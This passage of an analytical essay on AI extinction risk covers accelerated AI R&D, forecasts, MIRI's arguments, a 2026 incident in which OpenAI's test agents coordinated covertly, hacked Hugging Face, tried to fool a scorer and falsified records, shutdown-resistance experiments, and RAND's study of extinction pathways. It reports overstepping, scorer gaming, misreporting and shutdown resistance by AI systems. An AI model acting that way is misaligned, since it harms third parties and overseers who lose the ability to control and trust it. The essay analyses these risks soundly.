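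This estimate relies largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

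In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may well be exaggerating, but a twelvefold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress could both be real. If AI made people 12 times as fast at about 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, they would finish all of it about twice as fast.

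METR's estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

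Outsiders therefore largely have to trust METR, and there are decent reasons to do so. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply finding what they had predicted.

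In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company called exceeding 2 "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading.

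Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

This evidence doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. By McCandlish's account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could by default accelerate further. People still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant. METR's finding is good evidence for steps 2 and 3 of the loop, in which AI speeds up research and better models arrive sooner. It is much weaker evidence about which row of the table applies, because that depends on whether the next improvements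 will be harder to find. METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as when a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, there will be AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is very close to superintelligence.

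They began by converting METR's numbers. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone is multiplying the pace by about 1.7. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their existing model in which AI multiplies the pace by 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
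| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect on research speed of each extra point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods in the table aren't independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. They draw on METR's study of a single company, or on that company's reports about itself, so one error could shift several dates. The earliest date is also the least convincing. In August, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace by 1.7 in November. If the model was that far off, it may be wrong in ways that selecting its fastest runs won't fix. The researchers looked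 for the cause but reached no strong conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

Their earlier forecasts moved a lot too. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI fully automating coding in 2027. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median estimate for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. To their credit, they publish their revisions in both directions. But a forecast that has moved by years within twelve months could easily move again.

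Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under", and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His view seems a more reasonable reading of one redacted study than theirs. The timing claim is still a serious possibility on his estimate, and anybody who was confident in 2025 that AI agents were far from being able to do AI research should have changed their mind by now.

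### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Some critics doubt that there is a single scale of capability on which AI could surpass people. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has long been one of them. In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger, psychiatrist and co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in writing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026).

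Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it lacks knowledge it can get only by observing the world and running experiments. In his view, people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a scale of power from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element the general factor. He cites studies that found something similar in rats and primates, and one by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at forecasting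 politics and writing sonnets. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just below human level.

Alexander compares Pinker's argument to a joke paper from 2017, which gave a mock proof that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. It may be hard to say whether a short, fat person is larger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is larger than both.

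The evidence so far supports Alexander on the trend. In 2022, he predicted that larger models would stop making the elementary mistakes that GPT-3 made. Pinker answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it," but later models did stop making many of those mistakes. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Still, a general factor shows only that abilities tend to rise together, not how far they can rise or that they will all pass human level at about the same time.

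Recent reports suggest that AI's abilities remain very uneven. In *AI #196*, on 26 November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but he also called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. Alexander responds to such unevenness by arguing that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually beat people even at its relative weaknesses. That is right, but superintelligence could still arrive years after the first superhuman AI researcher.

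Pinker's point about observation is stronger than his point about scales, and the general factor isn't an answer to it. Thinking alone can't reveal how patients will respond to an untested drug. But human scientists have the same limitation, and a superintelligence only has to be better than they are. It could choose more informative experiments and run many at once. Most experiments in AI research also happen on computers, so the need to experiment would probably slow a superintelligence in biology or engineering more than it would slow the development of the superintelligence itself.

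Pinker (2026) continued the dispute on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that opens with the extermination scene from *AI 2027*. He notes that 2027, the scenario's most likely year, was then about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the machines kill people in mid-2030. The forecasters had given 2027 as the date for the AI breakthroughs that precede the killings, and they had returned to that date two weeks before his essay.

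### Does capability bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who fear superintelligence focus too much on capability and too little on power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have much the same brains as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago but are far more powerful, because they have better tools and institutions. People will have AI among their tools too, so they would not face a clever machine unaided.

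Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing products with it, and adopting those products, which they expect to be as slow as the adoption of electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories and retrained their workers. Hospitals, banks and courts have even more reason to be careful with AI, since mistakes there can do serious harm. In January 2026, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, similarly said that enormous inertia in the real world will delay complete social change, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

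This is a good argument against expecting AI to transform the whole economy in a couple of years. It is a weaker argument against recursive self-improvement, which needs only a few AI companies to adopt AI, and they adopt it faster than anyone else. Their researchers don't need a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory to use a model to write code. A company could therefore develop a superintelligence while most hospitals were still deciding whether to use a much older model.

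Slow adoption also restrains AI only where somebody has to adopt it first, and agents can already act without permission. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 from a training environment where OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. They hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though nobody there had decided to adopt them. The hack was a long way from decisive power, and people at Hugging Face found the intrusion and told OpenAI, which hadn't noticed.

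## Why would a highly capable AI act against people?

An AI that could overpower people would be dangerous only if it used that power in ways they did not want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would. Their argument doesn't depend on the AI being conscious, angry or evil, only on it having aims in a minimal sense, which MIRI illustrates with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish keeps adjusting its moves to win, and if you block one attack it finds another, though hardly anybody thinks it feels anything about chess.

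Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train an AI by rewarding what it does. They do not write aims into it, and they can't reliably read its aims afterwards.
2. The AI therefore ends up with aims that differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. More resources help with almost any aim, and so does continuing to run. A capable AI will try to secure both.
4. People are in its way, because they can switch it off and they use resources that it could use. It will remove them.
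5. Once the AI is more capable than people, they can't correct the mistake and try again.

Being fairly sure of each step does not justify being sure of the conclusion. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33%. *On AI Doom*, an essay from May 2026, puts Yudkowsky and Soares's probability of extinction at above 95% if somebody builds a superintelligence. Reaching that figure through these five steps requires being about 99% sure of each one.

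### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any aim. Bostrom named the thesis, and MIRI quotes his remark in *Superintelligence* that intelligence and motivation are "in a sense orthogonal", like the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible AI. A dim AI could try to cure cancer, and a brilliant one could try to make as many paper clips as possible. If Bostrom is right, a highly intelligent machine might realise that killing everyone is wrong and do it anyway, so the realisation many people hope for might not prevent it.

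The thesis is about which AIs are possible, so it can't show which ones developers are likely to build. In a blog post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". His doubt is sensible, because a company that trains a very able model on human writing may well get one with fairly human aims, even if an equally able paper-clip maker is possible.

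Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final aims will have the same intermediate aims. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care, because both would help it win more games. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) cites him for the claim that "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources". Bostrom later developed the idea and gave it its present name. He also thought an AI would usually try to preserve its aims, since a future version with different aims would stop working towards the present ones.

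A reader of Aaronson's blog objected to orthogonality, arguing that an AI making paper clips and an AI curing diseases would both want a large industrial base and better materials science. Aaronson replied that this sounded like instrumental convergence, another central belief of people who fear AI.

An AI could resist shutdown without any fear of death. Suppose an AI always chooses the plan most likely to finish its task. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 10% chance that somebody will use the switch before it finishes, so its chance of finishing is 90%. If it disables the switch, its chance is 97%, so it disables the switch. Now suppose its developers have managed to make it subtract 20 percentage points from the score of any plan that interferes with the switch. Disabling the switch then scores 77%, compared with 90% for leaving it alone, so the AI leaves it alone.

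Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown, but other aims could outweigh that reason, and it is much weaker for modest tasks. An AI that has to book a table for dinner gains almost nothing from acquiring more resources. MIRI replies that companies want AI that can complete long, difficult projects, which requires a strong tendency to find ways round obstacles. That is true of obstacles in general, but it doesn't rule out developers teaching an AI to treat human instructions differently from other obstacles.

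### What training puts into an AI

A modern AI model is an enormous set of numbers. In training, developers have the model attempt a task, score the result, and adjust the numbers slightly so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They repeat this a vast number of times. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who compared designing the learning algorithm to "designing the principle of evolution", since people don't design the model it produces.

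Training scores depend on what a model does, not on why it does it. Two models could both give honest answers throughout training, one because honesty is one of its aims and the other because it has learned to produce whatever scores well. Training can't separate them, because they earn the same scores, but they might behave very differently when a lie would score better.

The claim that developers can't see what they have made is less true than it was. *On AI Doom* describes work in which researchers followed a model's internal steps as it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the state capital. They also found a pattern of activity in Claude that was associated with desperation and grew stronger when the model struggled with a task. Turning the pattern up made the model more likely to cheat and to lie about its success, and turning it down stopped the cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares admire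 such work, but they say reading an AI's plan to escape is different from being able to build an AI that doesn't want to escape. The desperation experiment partly answers them, since the researchers changed the behaviour as well as observing it. But the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for, and an aim that had never affected what the model did would be much harder to find.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy with evolution that the resulting aims will not be the ones developers intended. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left humans with a taste for sweetness. People later invented sweeteners with no calories, and they drink diet cola even though they know why the taste evolved. In the same way, a superintelligence might understand exactly what its developers wanted and have no interest in achieving it.

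MIRI divides the problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing the right aim for an AI, and inner alignment means getting the chosen aim into it. In fairy tales, a genie grants a careless wish too literally, which would be a failure of outer alignment. MIRI thinks that developers can't even make such wishes yet, because they can't reliably give an AI the aim they have chosen.

Critics think the argument relies too heavily on the analogy with evolution. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that nearly all animals have quite normal preferences, and that people enjoy ice cream and not jet fuel. It calls the claim that AI will be seriously misaligned however people train it "barely justified". *On AI Doom* adds that some of the strangest results of evolution, such as the peacock's tail, come from sexual selection, which has no obvious equivalent in training. Developers can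 also look at what their training has produced and change it, which evolution can't do.

Other critics think human values are easy for an AI to learn. *Against Doom & Pause AI*, by Gyges, collects many of their arguments. One, from the researcher Beren Millidge, is that a model gets values mostly "for free" when it learns from human writing, because people write about their values all the time. Gyges also attacks the idea that developers will probably build a deadly AI because far more possible AIs would kill everyone than would not. Creationists similarly argue that useful proteins are too rare among all possible proteins to have evolved, but they did evolve, because natural selection isn't random.

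Gyges is right that counting possible AIs is a bad way to estimate what training will produce. That removes one argument for expecting bad aims, but it doesn't show that training produces good ones. Millidge's point shows more about what a model knows than about what it will do. As MIRI notes, an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. Today's models plainly understand most of what people want and mostly do as people ask, which few readers of Yudkowsky's early writing would have expected. It is unclear whether they would keep doing so when they could achieve more by doing something else.

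### Would a small error be fatal?

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving one human value out of an AI's aims can spoil all the others, so aims that are 95% right need not lead to a future 95% as good as it could have been. For example, a superintelligence that shared every human value except a liking for novelty might find the best possible day and make people relive it forever. They use this as an illustration and don't expect it to happen.

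They also consider an AI that cares only slightly about "free people getting what they want" and spends a billionth of the universe's resources on it, which would be plenty for everyone now alive. But such an AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might govern people for ever by the moral standards of the 2020s, or alter them until it liked them better. They think people would flourish only if the AI cared about them in exactly the right way, and that there are many more wrong ways to care about them.

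Yudkowsky and Soares's examples support a weaker conclusion than the title of their book. People are still alive in several of these futures, including the one with the endlessly repeated day, so those futures are existential catastrophes but not extinctions. Yudkowsky and Soares separately expect extinction because they think an AI grown by present methods probably won't care about people at all. The argument from small errors can't establish that claim, because it assumes an AI that does care.

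The good behavior of today's models is a harder objection for those who expect AI to act against people. They reply that a model may behave well 95% of the time for reasons that would no longer hold if it became more powerful. MIRI compares relying on this behavior to giving someone power in a board game to see if he would abuse high office, when he knows you are watching and would probably play nicely whatever his character.

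Polite behaviour is some evidence that an AI has good aims, but it isn't proof, because an AI with bad aims could behave well while it was being tested. It is better evidence when the model can't tell that it is being tested, or when it could gain something by misbehaving. Bad behaviour under observation is usually more informative than good behaviour, since even a dishonest official would usually wait for the auditor to leave before stealing. People who argue that an AI may be hiding bad aims need to say what good behaviour would count in its favour, or their argument will look impossible to refute.

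### From disobedience to killing

A disobedient AI might be a nuisance without being deadly. To explain how disobedience could lead to conflict, MIRI imagines an AI whose aim is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in its way are obstacles, just as a wall would be, but they are more dangerous because they could cut off its power or, as *On AI Doom* observes, build a second superintelligence to compete with it.

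But an AI powerful enough to kill everyone might also be powerful enough to take what it needed and make sure nobody could interfere, without killing anyone. The *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists this among the hopes the book tries to answer, along with the hope that people would remain valuable as trading partners.

Trade would offer people little protection. Farmers needed horses for thousands of years, but they kept far fewer once a tractor cost less than feeding a team. It is slightly more plausible that a superintelligence would leave people alone, but the nearest land, metal and energy are on Earth. If it covered most of the planet with power stations and computers, it could kill people without intending to.

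To drive humanity extinct, an AI would have to want resources on a huge scale and give almost no weight to human survival. If it placed even a small value on keeping people alive, it might need to set aside only a tiny share of its resources for all eight billion of them. Losing control of AI therefore requires fewer assumptions than extinction does, which is a good reason for Christiano to have been more confident about loss of control. Whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried is a separate question.

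### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best-documented case of AI agents working together in ways their developer had not authorised. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the tests. Each task required an agent to retrieve hidden data by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of these were unintentionally impossible.

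Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of the supposedly separate agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. More than 90% of 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack.

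Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers. They had also read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they had got each answer and fail them for cheating. Most of their later work went into finding a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so this effort gained them nothing.

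The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them recognised the attack as outside their task. One noted that it was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it still needed a solution. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. OpenAI also quotes agents that refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". This is evidence against the idea that an AI which understands human values will act on them. The agents that joined often understood those values quite well but gave in to pressure from the task or from other agents.

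OpenAI's analysis also supports the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. During one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, attempts to probe the test system and find hidden files became more common. The training then reinforced these attempts, because undetected cheating earned high scores. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to do the same in July.

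Some agents also showed something like instrumental convergence. They stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. But the agents showed little sign of a drive to survive. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because other agents would learn something from the result. Omohundro's theory can explain this, since it predicts that an agent will try to keep running only when doing so helps it achieve its aim. Still, the agents' behavior is a reason not to assume that an AI will protect itself at any cost.

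The agents also did not appear to be plotting against people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer. The same techniques could still mislead a human investigator.

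The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the limits of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report. They also had to use an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse much of the material, and some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Platformer quotes them admitting they couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them.

According to Platformer, Cotra wrote separately that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her alarm deserves to be taken seriously because she had just spent days reading what the agents did. But nobody can measure how close a takeover is, and the rest of the way may be much harder. These agents were trying to pass a test, while a takeover would require AI to pursue power over people for much longer and hide that pursuit from them.

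### An experiment on shutdown

Unlike the Hugging Face attack, controlled experiments let researchers change one thing at a time. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned each model that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The researchers wanted to see whether the model would allow the shutdown or interfere so that it could finish the problems.

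In the first tests, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 7 runs out of 100 despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later offered a more mundane explanation than self-preservation. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which was more important. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering with it.

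In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade's Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested more models and more wordings. They reported that some models still interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. Small changes in wording had large effects. The models were also more likely to disobey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put the standing instructions that are supposed to carry the most authority.

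The result changes so much with the wording that it is weak evidence of a settled aim of staying on. It fits better with training having pushed the models so hard towards finishing tasks that they treat an off switch as another obstacle. This is much the same mechanism as in the invented example of the 90% and 97% plans, and it would be worrying in a more capable system. But the experiment's stakes were very low, and the models could do nothing except finish some arithmetic. The experiment shows that developers in 2025 had not reliably taught models to accept shutdown, but not how hard that would be if they made it a priority.

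The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that current systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. It defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. It noted that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

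The Hugging Face attack came five months after the report appeared, and it ought to make the report's readers more worried about where AI is heading. But the attack did not meet the report's definition. OpenAI lost track for days of what its agents were doing, but began to stop the runs once it found out.

### Failures of machines or of people?

In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik blames people for the attack, rather than the AI. He argues that AI systems are still under the control of their human handlers, who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. He quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has followed AI for more than 40 years. She objects to describing the incident as rogue agents escaping from their cages and becoming a scheming swarm, and says that "the blame lies with the humans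 who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

There is plenty of evidence for human failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 5 July, OpenAI's security staff dealt with some of the damage without realising that agents were communicating. OpenAI says its own security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that it then told Hugging Face, though some accounts say Hugging Face alerted OpenAI. By 19 July, more than a week had passed since the attack began.

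OpenAI also found that precautions it already used elsewhere would have helped a great deal. In later tests, the instructions and software it uses with ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into the surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. Its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if OpenAI had switched it on for the original tests. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is inevitable has to explain why such ordinary measures would stop working.

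Mitchell is also right about the language. "Escape" suggests a creature that wants its freedom, but the agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. Saying they "wanted" that score can mislead too. The argument doesn't depend on such words, though. If we replace "the agents wanted to fool the scorer" with "the agents repeatedly changed their behaviour in ways that would fool the scorer", the risk to Hugging Face is the same.

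Hiltzik goes too far when he says the agents were still under human control. OpenAI could have stopped them if it had known what they were doing, but it didn't know for days. The warning is about exactly this kind of failure of human control. If engineers build a dam badly and it bursts, they are to blame, but the people downstream still drown. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. A well-aligned agent would have told somebody the task was impossible.

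Hiltzik's objection does have force against fatalism. If people caused the failure by neglecting safeguards, they can prevent the next one by using them, and they can hold companies responsible for neglecting them. The choices of those companies, and of the governments that regulate them, therefore matter more than any supposed will of the machines.

### Will people get a second chance?

The last step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that the first serious failure will also be the final one. Engineers normally learn from accidents. Investigators found out why early aircraft crashed, and later aircraft became safer. MIRI argues that this won't work for a superintelligence, because some alignment problems don't appear until an AI is capable enough to be dangerous, and by then a mistake could kill everyone. People would have to solve those problems on the "first critical try".

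Sceptics of this step would have predicted an event like the Hugging Face attack. A moderately capable system failed in public, nobody died, and its developer learned from it. OpenAI, which calls the attack a "warning shot", stopped using the model responsible, delayed some training, and began rewarding models for admitting that a task is impossible. The blog AI Optimism, which Gyges quotes, argues that this process can continue indefinitely, with each generation of controllable AI helping people to control the next.

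Its argument depends on developers noticing failures and fixing the cause, but they might remove only the visible signs. MIRI warns that penalising a model for dangerous thoughts can drive those thoughts "underground", so that the model stops writing them down but continues to act on them. If OpenAI had trained its agents never to mention cheating, its monitors would have detected less of it, and the agents might have cheated just as much.

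A fix that works on one model will probably work on a slightly better one but might fail on a far better one. If recursive self-improvement compressed several years of progress into a few months, developers would have less time to learn from each failure and might meet the dangerous problems almost all at once. If progress stayed gradual, this step in the argument would be much less convincing. Lawfare reasonably lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

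This step in the argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about speed than as a general law. Few people would expect one failed test to end humanity in 2026, but learning from mistakes is safe only while the mistakes stay small. Companies are deliberately making their systems more capable only months after the agents' last large mistake.

### Losing control without a hostile AI

People could also lose control of the future without any AI disobeying them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this possibility, starting from the observation that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and fight in its army, and a company needs workers and customers. People can therefore put pressure on both by striking, emigrating or refusing to buy.

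If AI could do nearly all this work more cheaply, the pressure would weaken. A government that raised most of its revenue by taxing automated companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or content, just as some governments with large oil revenues have neglected their citizens. A company that kept human managers for sentimental reasons might lose to one that didn't. Each decision to hand over a task could be sensible on its own, and every AI involved might do exactly what its owner asked.

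Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce one another until people had permanently lost their influence. Aligning each AI perfectly with its owner would not prevent this, because competition between the owners causes the problem. But voters and shareholders would still have legal power at the start, and they could use it to tax automated companies or reserve certain decisions for people. The immediate outcome would be disempowerment, which would lead to extinction only if it left people unable to secure food, land and energy for themselves.

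## Could an AI kill every human being, and could it be stopped in time?

Killing every human being is much harder than killing billions. People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and some spend months in submarines or at polar stations. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that anyone predicting extinction has to explain both why nobody would stop the disaster and why no group anywhere would survive it and adapt. An account of AI starting a terrible war does not explain either of these.

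### The last survivors

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, the RAND scientist, calculates that a disease lethal to 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The table applies the same arithmetic to a population of 8.3 billion.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million |
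| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999999% | Fewer than one |

By Vermeer's standard, humanity could recover even if only one person in a million survived. That is a little too optimistic, because recovery would also depend on where the survivors were. If the 830,000 survivors were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100, who would have to feed themselves without power, fuel or deliveries. Whole communities that the disease never reached would have better prospects. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a warning from Vermeer and his colleagues that a small population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". Humanity could therefore die out long after the original disaster.

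### What the RAND researchers found

The warning comes from *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. Vermeer proposed the study although he found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove this by analysing whether an AI could cause extinction using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, but they did not examine whether it would try.

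The RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries own, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. The CNN story that Scripps News carried instead claims that people generally understand nuclear weapons to be capable of killing everyone. RAND's conclusion has better support, because the researchers considered how much ash the explosions could produce and how much farmland the fallout could reach. But it applies only to today's weapons. The Debrief quotes Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, as saying that extinction would take "more and bigger bombs", which he thinks a country could build if it really wanted to.

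The team considered three ways in which AI might start a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that somebody had to carry the Stuxnet worm into Iran's facilities on a USB drive. This isolation makes unauthorised control much less likely, though it can fail, as it did with Stuxnet. It offers no protection against deception, because a false report of an attack could reach a president through honest officials.

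Disease worried the RAND team more. Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The report says more cautiously that the team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard about it. An AI would have to reach them while the power stations and data centres it depended on were losing their staff.

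The team's most surprising finding, and the one that most damaged their hypothesis about AI, concerned the climate. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make much stronger greenhouse gases, and the researchers concluded that enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". AI would have to arrange manufacturing on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors. The researchers admitted that it was unclear what AI would contribute, and the threat might not need AI at all.

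Across the three scenarios, the researchers identified four things that an AI would need:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed
4. the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have gone

Vermeer writes that an AI would need all four to succeed, but that somebody could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps unintentionally. He concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but is not an absurd possibility. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on many possible causes, also concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out.

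The study is good evidence against the assumption that an AI with access to terrible weapons could easily kill everyone. It is weaker evidence that no AI could, because the three people who examined the three threats found no sure method, but an AI might be much better than they are at finding one. Looking at each threat separately also makes extinction seem harder than it might be. The researchers acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several threats, in which case no single one would have to kill nearly everybody.

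### Acting in the physical world

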